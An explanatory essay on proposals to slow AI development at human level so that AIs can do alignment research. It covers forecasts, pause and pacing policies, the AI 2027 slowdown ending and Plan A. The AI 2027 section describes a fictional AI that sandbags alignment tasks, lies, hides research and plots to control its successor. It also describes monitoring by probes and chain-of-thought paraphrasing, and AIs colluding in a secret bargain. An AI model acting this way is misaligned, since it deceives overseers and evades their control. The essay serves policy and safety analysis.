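# Slowing AI development at human level to use AI for alignment research

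## What it means to stretch the time between human-level AI and superintelligence

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Today's methods are imperfect, and no one has shown that they would work on systems far more capable than the people supervising them. Some researchers, companies and campaigners therefore want to slow AI development once AI is about as good as top human experts at intellectual work ("human-level AI"). Large numbers of these AIs could then work on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A longer interval between human-level AI and superintelligence could let them finish more of this work.

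Without a deliberate slowdown, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence may be short. Building a better AI is intellectual work that includes devising training methods, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. An AI that can do this work speeds up the development of its successor, which does the work even better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

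An AI that can do this research can probably do some safety research too, which is the reason for hope. But a misaligned AI in the same job could sabotage the work or shape its successor to its own goals. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that it would be "insane" to start the loop and "fully hand over the controls" to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

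### The milestones, and how fast AI might pass them

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed attempt to put numbers on all this. The group, which also wrote the scenario AI 2027, marks out five milestones:

1. Automated Coder: an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff.
2. Superhuman AI Researcher: an AI that fully automates AI research. It also matches the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.
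3. Superintelligent AI Researcher: an AI whose margin over the project's best human researcher is twice that researcher's margin over the median one.
4. Top-expert-dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. Artificial superintelligence: an AI whose margin over the best humans is twice their margin over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

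Human-level AI in the sense used here is roughly the fourth of these.

How quickly AI gets from one milestone to the next depends mostly on research taste. Once AIs write all the code, faster coding helps less and less because the project runs short of chips for experiments, so further speed has to come from choosing better experiments. Good ideas get harder to find, but the AIs also get better at finding them. If the AIs improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow the Superhuman AI Researcher within months. If they don't, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more chips. The group's simulations include both outcomes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put a 30% chance on getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% on under three years. Daniel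 Kokotajlo, another forecaster, trusts the model less on this question than on when the milestones begin.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, uses 1.5 years as the time from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at full speed. The group offers this figure "for the sake of example" and describes itself as highly uncertain. Strictly speaking, this period comes before the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, since it ends about when human-level AI begins. But AIs would take over AI research during this period, and the group is confident that serious slowing should start by roughly the beginning of it.

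Forecasts have since moved earlier. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from this that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. It put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

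Not everyone accepts the second step. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Expertise in every field may also need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the group's model in which AIs are slow to learn whether good experimental scores carry over to real use. That change alone delays top-expert-dominating AI in the model from June 2027 to February 2029. If the sceptics are right, some of the delay that others want to create by policy will happen anyway.

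### A worked example

Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes 90 research projects of similar size, and that AIs finish three a month. If superintelligence arrives after 18 months, they will have finished 54 of the 90, or 60%. Another year would give them 30 months, enough to finish all 90.

The extra twelve months are a realistic delay to consider, at least for one country acting alone, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of such policies, uses the same figures of 18 months at full speed and at most 12 months of delay.

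A steady three projects a month is the least plausible part of the example, because the AIs would be improving all the while. Say instead that they finish one a month for the first six months, two a month for the next six, and four a month for the last six. At full speed that comes to 42 projects, or 47%. Now the extra year is worth very different amounts depending on where it falls:

| Where the extra 12 months fall | Projects finished | Share of 90 |
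|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 42 | 47% |
| At the start, at one project a month | 54 | 60% |
| At the end, at four a month | 90 | 100% |

The main reason to slow down late, once AI reaches human level, is that the AIs are more useful then and, in the AI Futures Project's view, going too fast is also more dangerous.

In some ways, though, this arithmetic overstates the value of delay. If the problem takes 900 projects instead of 90, the extra year at the steady rate raises the finished share only from 6% to 10%. Gan argues more generally that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how well it does. The example also assumes that every finished project is correct, but some of the AIs' results may be wrong in ways that people can't detect. Some results may also build on one another, so that adding more AIs doesn't help. A company could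 also finish all 90 projects in the original 18 months, without a delay, by giving alignment enough extra AI labour to complete five a month.

### Four kinds of slowdown

People who talk about "slowing AI" can mean quite different policies, and an objection to one often doesn't touch another.

A fixed pause halts improvements to the most capable models until a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. It is easy to state and fairly easy to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests one as a stopgap, during which companies would use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.

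A conditional pause lasts until a stated condition is met. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. This ties the length of the pause to its purpose, but somebody has to judge when the condition is met, and the pause could last indefinitely if it never is.

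With a capability ceiling, developers may build AI up to some level and no further. Below that level they can go on making models cheaper, putting them to use and studying them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is the most ambitious version, a scenario in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A ceiling suits the idea of using AIs for alignment research particularly well, since capable AIs remain available throughout. (Gan's "risk ceiling" is a different thing, a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe.)

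Pacing, in the narrow sense, means running frontier development below full speed without stopping it. For instance, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on making models more capable. They estimate that this cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year if it started in January 2027. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

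Definitions of "pacing" differ. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines it as intervening to delay when developers reach a given capability level, which would cover all four policies. The paper also distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a constant cap on research compute, from pacing that applies only when a risk assessment or capability threshold calls for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, includes such a condition in its definition, under which companies get incentives to move resources into safety or into spreading existing AI if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) presents pacing as an alternative to a pause. It means choosing how fast to go by limiting inputs, requiring developers to pass safety standards before they continue, or allowing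 only so much progress in a given period.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

For years, people who feared extinction from AI mostly didn't consider slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a community that dismissed the idea as futile, uncooperative or impossible to coordinate, while enthusiastically taking on enormous technical problems. One argument Grace had heard against slowing down now resembles a plan for slowing down. The argument was that safety work is probably best done just before dangerous AI arrives, so perhaps the best strategy is to get as close as possible, then stop and do the safety work.

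In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the first slowdown proposal to reach a wide public. Its open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was not timed to the arrival of human-level AI. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatories, but the companies had not paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

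In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers said they hoped that companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely, and that the letter would build political will for oversight. They conceded that the oversight itself would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the length of the pause had little to do with its purpose.

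That mismatch drew criticism even from people who thought AI might destroy the world. In *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reported on a debate among them and noted that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most thought the companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big models anyway. Other objections were that hardware would keep improving during the pause, so progress might resume with a jump, and that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones. Alexander granted that a pause would give alignment researchers more time, but thought this kind of pause made poor use of it.

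Alexander described an alternative called a "surgical pause". It should start right before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and last nearly as long as the lead over less careful rivals. For example, if the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the pause should last just under two years. But people may not know when they are on the verge or how big the lead is. According to Alexander, supporters of the surgical pause suggested being very conservative about both.

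In the 2023 proposals, models were mainly something for human researchers to experiment on, while in those from 2026 the models would also do much of the research. This makes a late pause look more valuable, but also makes the plan depend on how far people can trust the models' work.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI companies write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, so the employees ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

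*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 entries, some anonymous, for launch day, 28 July, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has also argued for pacing in essays. They don't all seem to want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow a "deadly race", while Sutskever warned that a badly run effort could make matters worse.

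In the statement, the employees ask for much less than the signatories of the 2023 letter, who wanted companies to stop training at once. The employees want the ability to slow down later, and no company has to change anything now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The employees say the extra time would be used to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they don't specify at what capability level a slowdown should begin, how long it should last or what mechanism to use. Nearly four months later, Leicht, who supports preparing to pace, complained that still no one knew what pacing meant in practice.

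## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month through the automation of AI research. The scenario's two endings diverge in October 2027, when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using an AI that it has reason to distrust. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it, and AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a weaker model, and humans stay in control.

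### The evidence against Agent-4

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which corresponds to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each week they make a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at hard tasks. A small part of the training was meant to instil honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, this training could not distinguish honest answers from ones that merely looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 cares about succeeding and about pushing AI forward, and treats its developers' rules much as a profit-seeking executive treats regulations. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

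OpenBrain uses an older model, Agent-3, to test Agent-4. In these tests, copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them. Noise would normally make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been putting effort into doing those tasks badly. Probes that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover while it works on unrelated things. In separate experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the alignment team found that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably remove or detect this kind of scheming.

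None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming. The probes often give false alarms, and the less worried researchers argue that Agent-4 can't do much harm while Agent-3 monitors it. DeepCent is only two months behind. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design something more transparent, but the company's leaders hesitate. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up a joint committee with the company, which votes 6–4 to slow down. (In the race ending it votes 6–4 the other way, on the same evidence.)

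### Going back to a model that people can read

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times the alignment expertise it had. They isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies can't coordinate a story, so they contradict one another. From their lies, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability, the problem of understanding what goes on inside a model, and was hiding the results so that it could use them on Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

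The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English, known as a chain of thought. Agent-4 reasoned in "neuralese", passing long lists of numbers from one step of its thinking to the next. A model that picks each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on about 17 bits at a time (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). Each neuralese list contains thousands of numbers and could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. Giving up neuralese makes Safer-1 weaker. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

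Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much like Agent-4's. But people can read what it is thinking, so they would notice any substantial plotting. To keep the thoughts honest, OpenBrain never rewards them for looking nice, and it paraphrases them automatically, which makes it hard for the model to hide messages in its choice of words. On large tasks, it uses separate copies of the model to make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

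The researchers then train versions of Safer-1 in different ways, read each version's reasoning to see which of the intended goals it learned, and adjust the training. They might make it harder for a model to realise that it is in training, or have AIs debate one another to expose false claims. They might also raise the share of computing power that goes to alignment training from 1% to around 40%. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-3 returns to a more powerful design like Agent-4's, with reasoning that Safer-2 can read but humans can't. From then on, each generation of AIs oversees the next.

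| Model | Scenario date | Speed-up of AI research | Can humans read its reasoning? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50-fold, then 70-fold | No | No |
| Safer-1 | End of October 2027 | 20-fold | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 in October | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200-fold | Not fully | Its safety case convinces the researchers |
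| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | No | Yes, though the researchers can't be sure |

Throughout the slowdown, AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without them. Humans stay involved because they don't fully trust the AIs. They read the experiment reports and the safety cases (arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), argue about them and decide what to do next.

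The strategy depends on a readable model being capable enough to do the research. In the story, Safer-1 starts at less than a third of Agent-4's speed, and its readable successor makes up the whole gap by January, which is a generous assumption. If thinking in English held the AIs back more or for longer, DeepCent would pull ahead before the work was finished, or the readable AIs might never be good enough to finish it. AI 2027 predicts that neuralese will become worthwhile by about April 2027. It also allows for a happier case in which the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and no one would have to fall back on a weaker design.

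Researchers who discard every model whose reasoning looks bad may be selecting for a model that is good at making its reasoning look fine. After Safer-2, they can no longer check the reasoning directly. By April 2028, AIs have written most of the safety case and most of the tests for Safer-4, a superintelligence, and people disagree about whether it is aligned. Some beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind.

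### American chips and a Chinese deal

OpenBrain needs more computing power to protect its position. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, about five times what DeepCent has. The other companies' leaders cooperate in return for concessions, including places in the merged project.

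By December DeepCent has matched OpenBrain's capabilities. China fears that the American advantage in chips will soon decide the race, so it wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that it could catch the other cheating, so they agree on nothing. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, thanks to its extra chips and to cyberattacks that slow China's progress by 40%. The President decides to try to win outright.

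The US and China reach a deal only in July 2028, three months after Safer-4 arrives, and their AIs negotiate it. DeepCent's newest model, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. It and Safer-4 agree to design a third AI whose first priority is to enforce their bargain. Both countries begin replacing their chips with new ones that can run only that AI. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while China hears a cover story about a peace treaty. The deal averts a war but adds no time for alignment research, because superintelligence already exists.

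### How much time the slowdown gains

OpenBrain needs about three months, from October 2027 to January 2028, to regain the capability it had before the vote. This uses up its two-month lead. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending.

Most of that delay comes before AI reaches human level in the broad sense. Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, appears in February, and the superintelligent Safer-4 follows in April. Even in the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives about two months after human-level AI.

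The AIs work fast, so they could do years of research on the unsolved alignment problem in three months. Two months at Safer-1's 20-fold speed equal 40 months of research at the human pace. This probably overstates the gain, because the 20-fold figure describes progress in making AI more capable. Alignment research may speed up less, especially if people have to read and understand the results before anyone can rely on them.

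### How much luck it needs

The authors do not recommend this ending. They wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation of the story, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They think the committee is right to slow down in October, but they reject many of the later choices and admit to "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like this ending, though most of the company employees they had talked to didn't expect to need a slowdown.

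An obvious objection is that too much has to go right:

- OpenBrain catches Agent-4. The authors think it "very plausible" that a real company would miss the signs.
- The committee votes to slow down. If one of the six had voted the other way, it would have tied.
- Agent-4 goes quietly. It handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and the authors think an AI this capable could probably hack some of the servers it runs on. OpenBrain even uses its help to train Safer-1.
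- The new training method works within about two months, and the AIs' later safety cases are correct.
- The rival American companies give up their computing power without going to court.
- China neither starts a war nor gets to superintelligence first.
- The few people who control the AIs don't use them to seize power. Some of them are tempted.

The ending is fragile even if each of these seven steps is quite likely. If each had an 80% chance, to pick a number for illustration, and they were independent, all seven would happen about 21% of the time. They aren't fully independent, since a company careful enough to catch Agent-4 would probably also do better alignment research. Some of the failures might also be survivable.

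In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should. The team had tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if two or three months were too short to solve alignment, but couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic. A longer slowdown required geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make. Lifland thought this difficulty was worth knowing about. He also wanted a second ending to show what success might look like and to keep readers from thinking the team was more certain of disaster than it was.

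This seems a fair defence of the ending as a forecast, but it is also a reason not to treat the ending as a plan. Even people trying to write a success story could not fit in a longer slowdown with a two-month lead and no agreement with China. Plan A, their later recommendation, starts from such an agreement, in which the United States and China commit to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

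### The scenario's record by late 2026

The scenario's vote on Agent-4 is still ten months away, so events haven't yet tested the slowdown itself, but they are evidence about whether the world might face such a choice on roughly the scenario's schedule.

The authors moved their forecasts later, and then earlier again. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI (roughly, human-level AI) when they published, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. By then the group's forecast for AI that could do AI research on its own had moved to the early 2030s.

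Within months the forecasts reversed direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again in the next update and was somewhat more confident in them. Its latest forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher is close to the scenario's original date for Agent-4.

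The measured pace looks similar too. In the scenario, the best AI at the end of 2026 doubles the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was also roughly a doubling. The two measures differ slightly, since the scenario's figure excludes gains from adding more chips, but they give little reason to think that reality is far behind the scenario.

In the scenario, a slowdown gets serious consideration only after a leaked memo and a public scandal in October 2027. Politics has moved earlier in the real world, where AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. This gives governments more time to prepare than the scenario's committee had.

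## Plan A: holding AI at top-expert level for years

In Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, an agreement between the United States and China gives alignment researchers about ten years, compared with a few months in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

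Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the American government makes only good choices. Every other government is assumed to follow its own interests and undermine America when it has a reason to. The scenario is therefore an argument that a wise American policy could work, but it is little evidence about whether America will have one.

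### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, AI companies earn more money in 2027 and 2028 but still need human programmers. AI is the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Both countries stop improving their best models for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other, and development resumes in January 2030.

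From then on, the two governments raise a shared capability ceiling. The existing companies still train the models and sell access to them, but only in data centres that both sides can inspect. The companies reach top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s, instead of in 2030 as they would have at full speed.

From that point, companies may build more chips and run more copies, but no one may build a smarter model until alignment research has caught up, which happens around 2040. Governments then give aligned AIs the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches, while human leaders continue to make day-to-day policy. The AIs start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Alexander describes this last step as a storytelling convenience. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of getting it right, people should give them that time.

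The "decade" is therefore the length of the whole slowdown, and the complete halt takes up at most half of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed the plan at length in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He dates the halt to the mid-2030s at one point in the interview and the late 2030s at another.

The scenario's start date already looks too late. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal begins, and the group's later forecasts are earlier still. He also told 80,000 Hours that he would now write the opening differently, because the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. This would bring some of the benefits sooner, and China would take the offer more seriously if the United States had already made sacrifices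 at home, though China would catch up a little in the meantime.

### Why the halt comes at top-expert level

Kokotajlo thinks AIs at this level are strong enough to transform the economy and do alignment research, but weak enough that people can probably control them with fairly ordinary techniques, because humans can still judge their work. If a human expert could have done a task, another expert can review the AI's work and say what it should have done. Much beyond this level, AIs would be doing research that nobody could follow, and people would have to rely on the same AIs to explain it. Alexander adds that top-expert AIs might be similar enough to current ones for today's alignment methods to mostly keep working.

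Stopping at a lower level would be safer at first, but it would give up most of the AI research labour that the halt is meant to provide. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment even in a decade. A lower ceiling would also bring fewer economic benefits, and a secret project could more easily overtake the legal ones. For these reasons he prefers Plan A to Plan S, the group's name for halting AI progress altogether, though he says he might switch if it turned out that such a ban could last for decades.

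Drawing the line at top-expert level is difficult partly because AIs don't improve evenly. By the time a model matches the best experts in its weakest subjects, it will probably be far ahead of them in its strongest. If its strongest subjects include hacking or persuasion, an AI "at human level" might already be more than people can handle. The plan includes a separate limit on persuasion. But *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of open problems the AI Futures Project published a day after the scenario, acknowledges that nobody has worked out exactly what this limit would forbid, or how to tell persuading someone from helping them learn.

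### Why ten years and not a hundred

Even if a longer delay would make superintelligence safer, the plan stops at ten years because other dangers grow in the meantime, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The biggest of these is that the deal collapses. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the arrangement between Russia and America broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter explaining the team's modelling put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at around 50%. Spread evenly over eleven years, that is about 6% a year. At that rate, a deal would have a 28% chance of surviving for twenty years and a 4% chance of surviving for fifty.

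These figures could overstate the risk of a long deal. Kokotajlo expects the agreement to become more stable as it ages, because each year gives the countries more to lose by breaking it. If he's right, the yearly risk would fall over time.

Hidden projects are another reason not to wait too long. Alexander reports that the group estimates a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The same commenter gave such a project about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, so training that now takes a city-sized data centre might one day need only the hardware in a university department. Inspectors could not then be confident of finding it. Alexander thinks governments could slow this process cheaply, but might need authoritarian measures or a general economic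 slowdown to stop it.

Each year of delay also carries some risk from dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which an aligned superintelligence might prevent. Early on, another year of alignment research might reduce the danger from AI by much more than this added risk. Later years would reduce it by less, and at some point further delay would do more harm than good. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would justify a somewhat longer delay than the others do, but still decades, not centuries.

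None of this is a reason to choose ten years in particular. Kokotajlo said that ten was a round number close to the optimum in the group's modelling, and that the people in charge should adjust it as they learn more. For instance, they should wait longer if alignment is going badly, and stop sooner if the AIs look well aligned and the next president is about to abandon the deal anyway.

### The alignment programme

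Kokotajlo thinks it would be crazy to expect to solve alignment in three months. Developers can't rely on fixing problems as they appear, because a clever misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to. The way AIs work may change several times between now and superintelligence, and after each change researchers might have to stop, reassess and redo some of the training. Safer methods may also be less efficient. A company in a close race would fall hopelessly behind if it used a method that needed ten times as much computing power. If computing power keeps growing while capabilities are capped, he thinks the world could make up that tenfold difference in a year or two.

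The programme starts with AIs that may well be misaligned. At this stage, safety depends on confining and monitoring them, and the aim is to get enough useful work out of them to build more trustworthy AIs.

The next step is to make expert-level AIs honest, mostly by ordinary experiment. Researchers change the training, see how the AIs change, and try to understand how they work internally. Some of the work is mundane. For example, companies currently train models on large collections of programming tasks, some of which can't be solved as intended, so the model can earn a reward only by cheating. Companies look for and remove these tasks, but in a race this isn't their top priority. With more time, they could clean up the data properly. They could also keep AIs reasoning in readable English, even if neuralese turned out to be five times as efficient, and redesign the training so that the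 AIs depended more on the readable reasoning.

Kokotajlo thinks that holding AI at this level for a couple of years, with huge investment, could produce AIs that are honest and cooperative as far as anyone can tell. He imagines a textbook that explains which part of the training teaches a model the concept of honesty and which part makes the model act on it. He calls such AIs "non-robustly virtuous" because no one could prove that they would stay honest in untested situations. They might also make a mistake when designing their successors.

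Once people have honest AIs, they can put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo talks of a billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, or 100 billion researcher-years of thought every year. But when each result depends on the one before, speed is the limit, and a year provides only a century of consecutive thinking. That is still a lot, and he finds it plausible that these AIs would solve alignment in a few years.

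The last step is to find systems whose safety people can understand or even prove. These might be only partly neural networks, or not neural networks at all. Alexander's best case is a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove to be aligned, or at least "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it. Another possibility is a chain of trust, in which a generation of AIs that people have very good reasons to trust builds a still more trustworthy one. Kokotajlo accepts that there may be no robust solution. In that case the halt continues, since the plan sets no deadline for building superintelligence.

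The most doubtful step is probably getting from untrusted AIs to honest ones. According to Kokotajlo, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, expect the plan to fail there. They think the people in charge would approve an AI that only seemed aligned, and all later research would then come from untrustworthy AIs. Kokotajlo's own main worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous system, most likely in the first few years, when they have the least experience.

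### Publishing the research

The plan relies on "total research transparency" to remedy poor judgement by regulators. Companies would publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations would stay private because they would be handled in separate data centres. The finished models would be kept secure so that terrorists couldn't steal a copy and remove its safety training.

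Everyone working on alignment could then learn from everyone else's experiments. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* puts the idea in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Regulators would no longer have to take a company's word that a system was safe, because rivals would have the information and the motive to point out problems. Outsiders could also check whether a chief executive or president had secretly trained AIs to be loyal to them. Since anyone could use the published methods, many companies in many countries would reach the ceiling, so none would have a monopoly on the best AI.

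The obvious drawback for the United States is that it would hand its methods to China. In the scenario, it keeps its lead in computing power but gives up its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo thinks transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. Even some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would be enough. He would be happy to get independent auditors who could verify what companies told them, but he worries that companies or governments would corrupt the auditors.

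Kokotajlo has a little evidence that transparency matters. His group has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of them began with America and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in one of them, the players dropped transparency and kept cutting the amount of computing power that companies could use for AI development. After several years they had made little progress on alignment, because few people could work with the AIs and the AIs weren't doing alignment research. A new administration then let companies develop AI at full speed, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls this sort of thing happening roughly twice. A handful of role-playing games run by the group that proposed the plan can't establish how governments would behave, but these games illustrate how a slowdown could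 last for years without making the world safer.

### An economy that doubles every year

Daily life still changes quickly under Plan A, despite the slowdown in AI development. By 2032–33 the American economy is growing by about 85% a year. A human workforce grows by a few percent a year at most, but companies can double the number of AIs and robots once or twice a year. When these workers can do nearly everything that people can, the economy grows about as fast as their numbers do. Governments find this destabilising and limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots through permits that companies can trade.

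The proceeds pay for a "citizens' dividend", which replaces people's wages. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Kokotajlo expects people to like the wealth but to find the period as a whole "bewildering and scary".

This abundance gives voters and governments a reason to keep the deal, and it is meant to win over people who want AI for economic growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor.

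Most economists would not accept these numbers. In its list of open problems, the AI Futures Project says the mainstream view is that growth will continue at about 3% a year, and it describes its own economic model as "relatively scrappy". Mowshowitz finds the growth figures optimistic but thinks the recommendations hold without them. The case for delay largely does, since it depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be rather than how rich people get beforehand. But slower growth would shrink the dividend and give the public less reason to accept ten years of restrictions.

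### Better algorithms and spare chips

Much of the plan relies on controlling large data centres. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader argued that controls on data centres would then be useless, and that total transparency would give everyone the algorithm. The reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, as they do with nuclear weapons research.

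Defenders of the plan replied that it also restricts algorithmic research, and that most algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, which only big data centres can run. Secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, and if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Another defender pointed out that people have tried and failed for years to design AIs that learn as efficiently as brains, so a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year.

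Past failures are weaker evidence once there are a billion expert AIs. Regulators could forbid the AIs to work on more efficient algorithms, but in the last stage of the alignment programme the AIs invent entirely new kinds of AI, and some of those might be more efficient as well as safer. The group isn't sure how much a limit on large experiments would slow progress. If it wouldn't slow progress much, the group says, the plan may need to limit total computing power instead.

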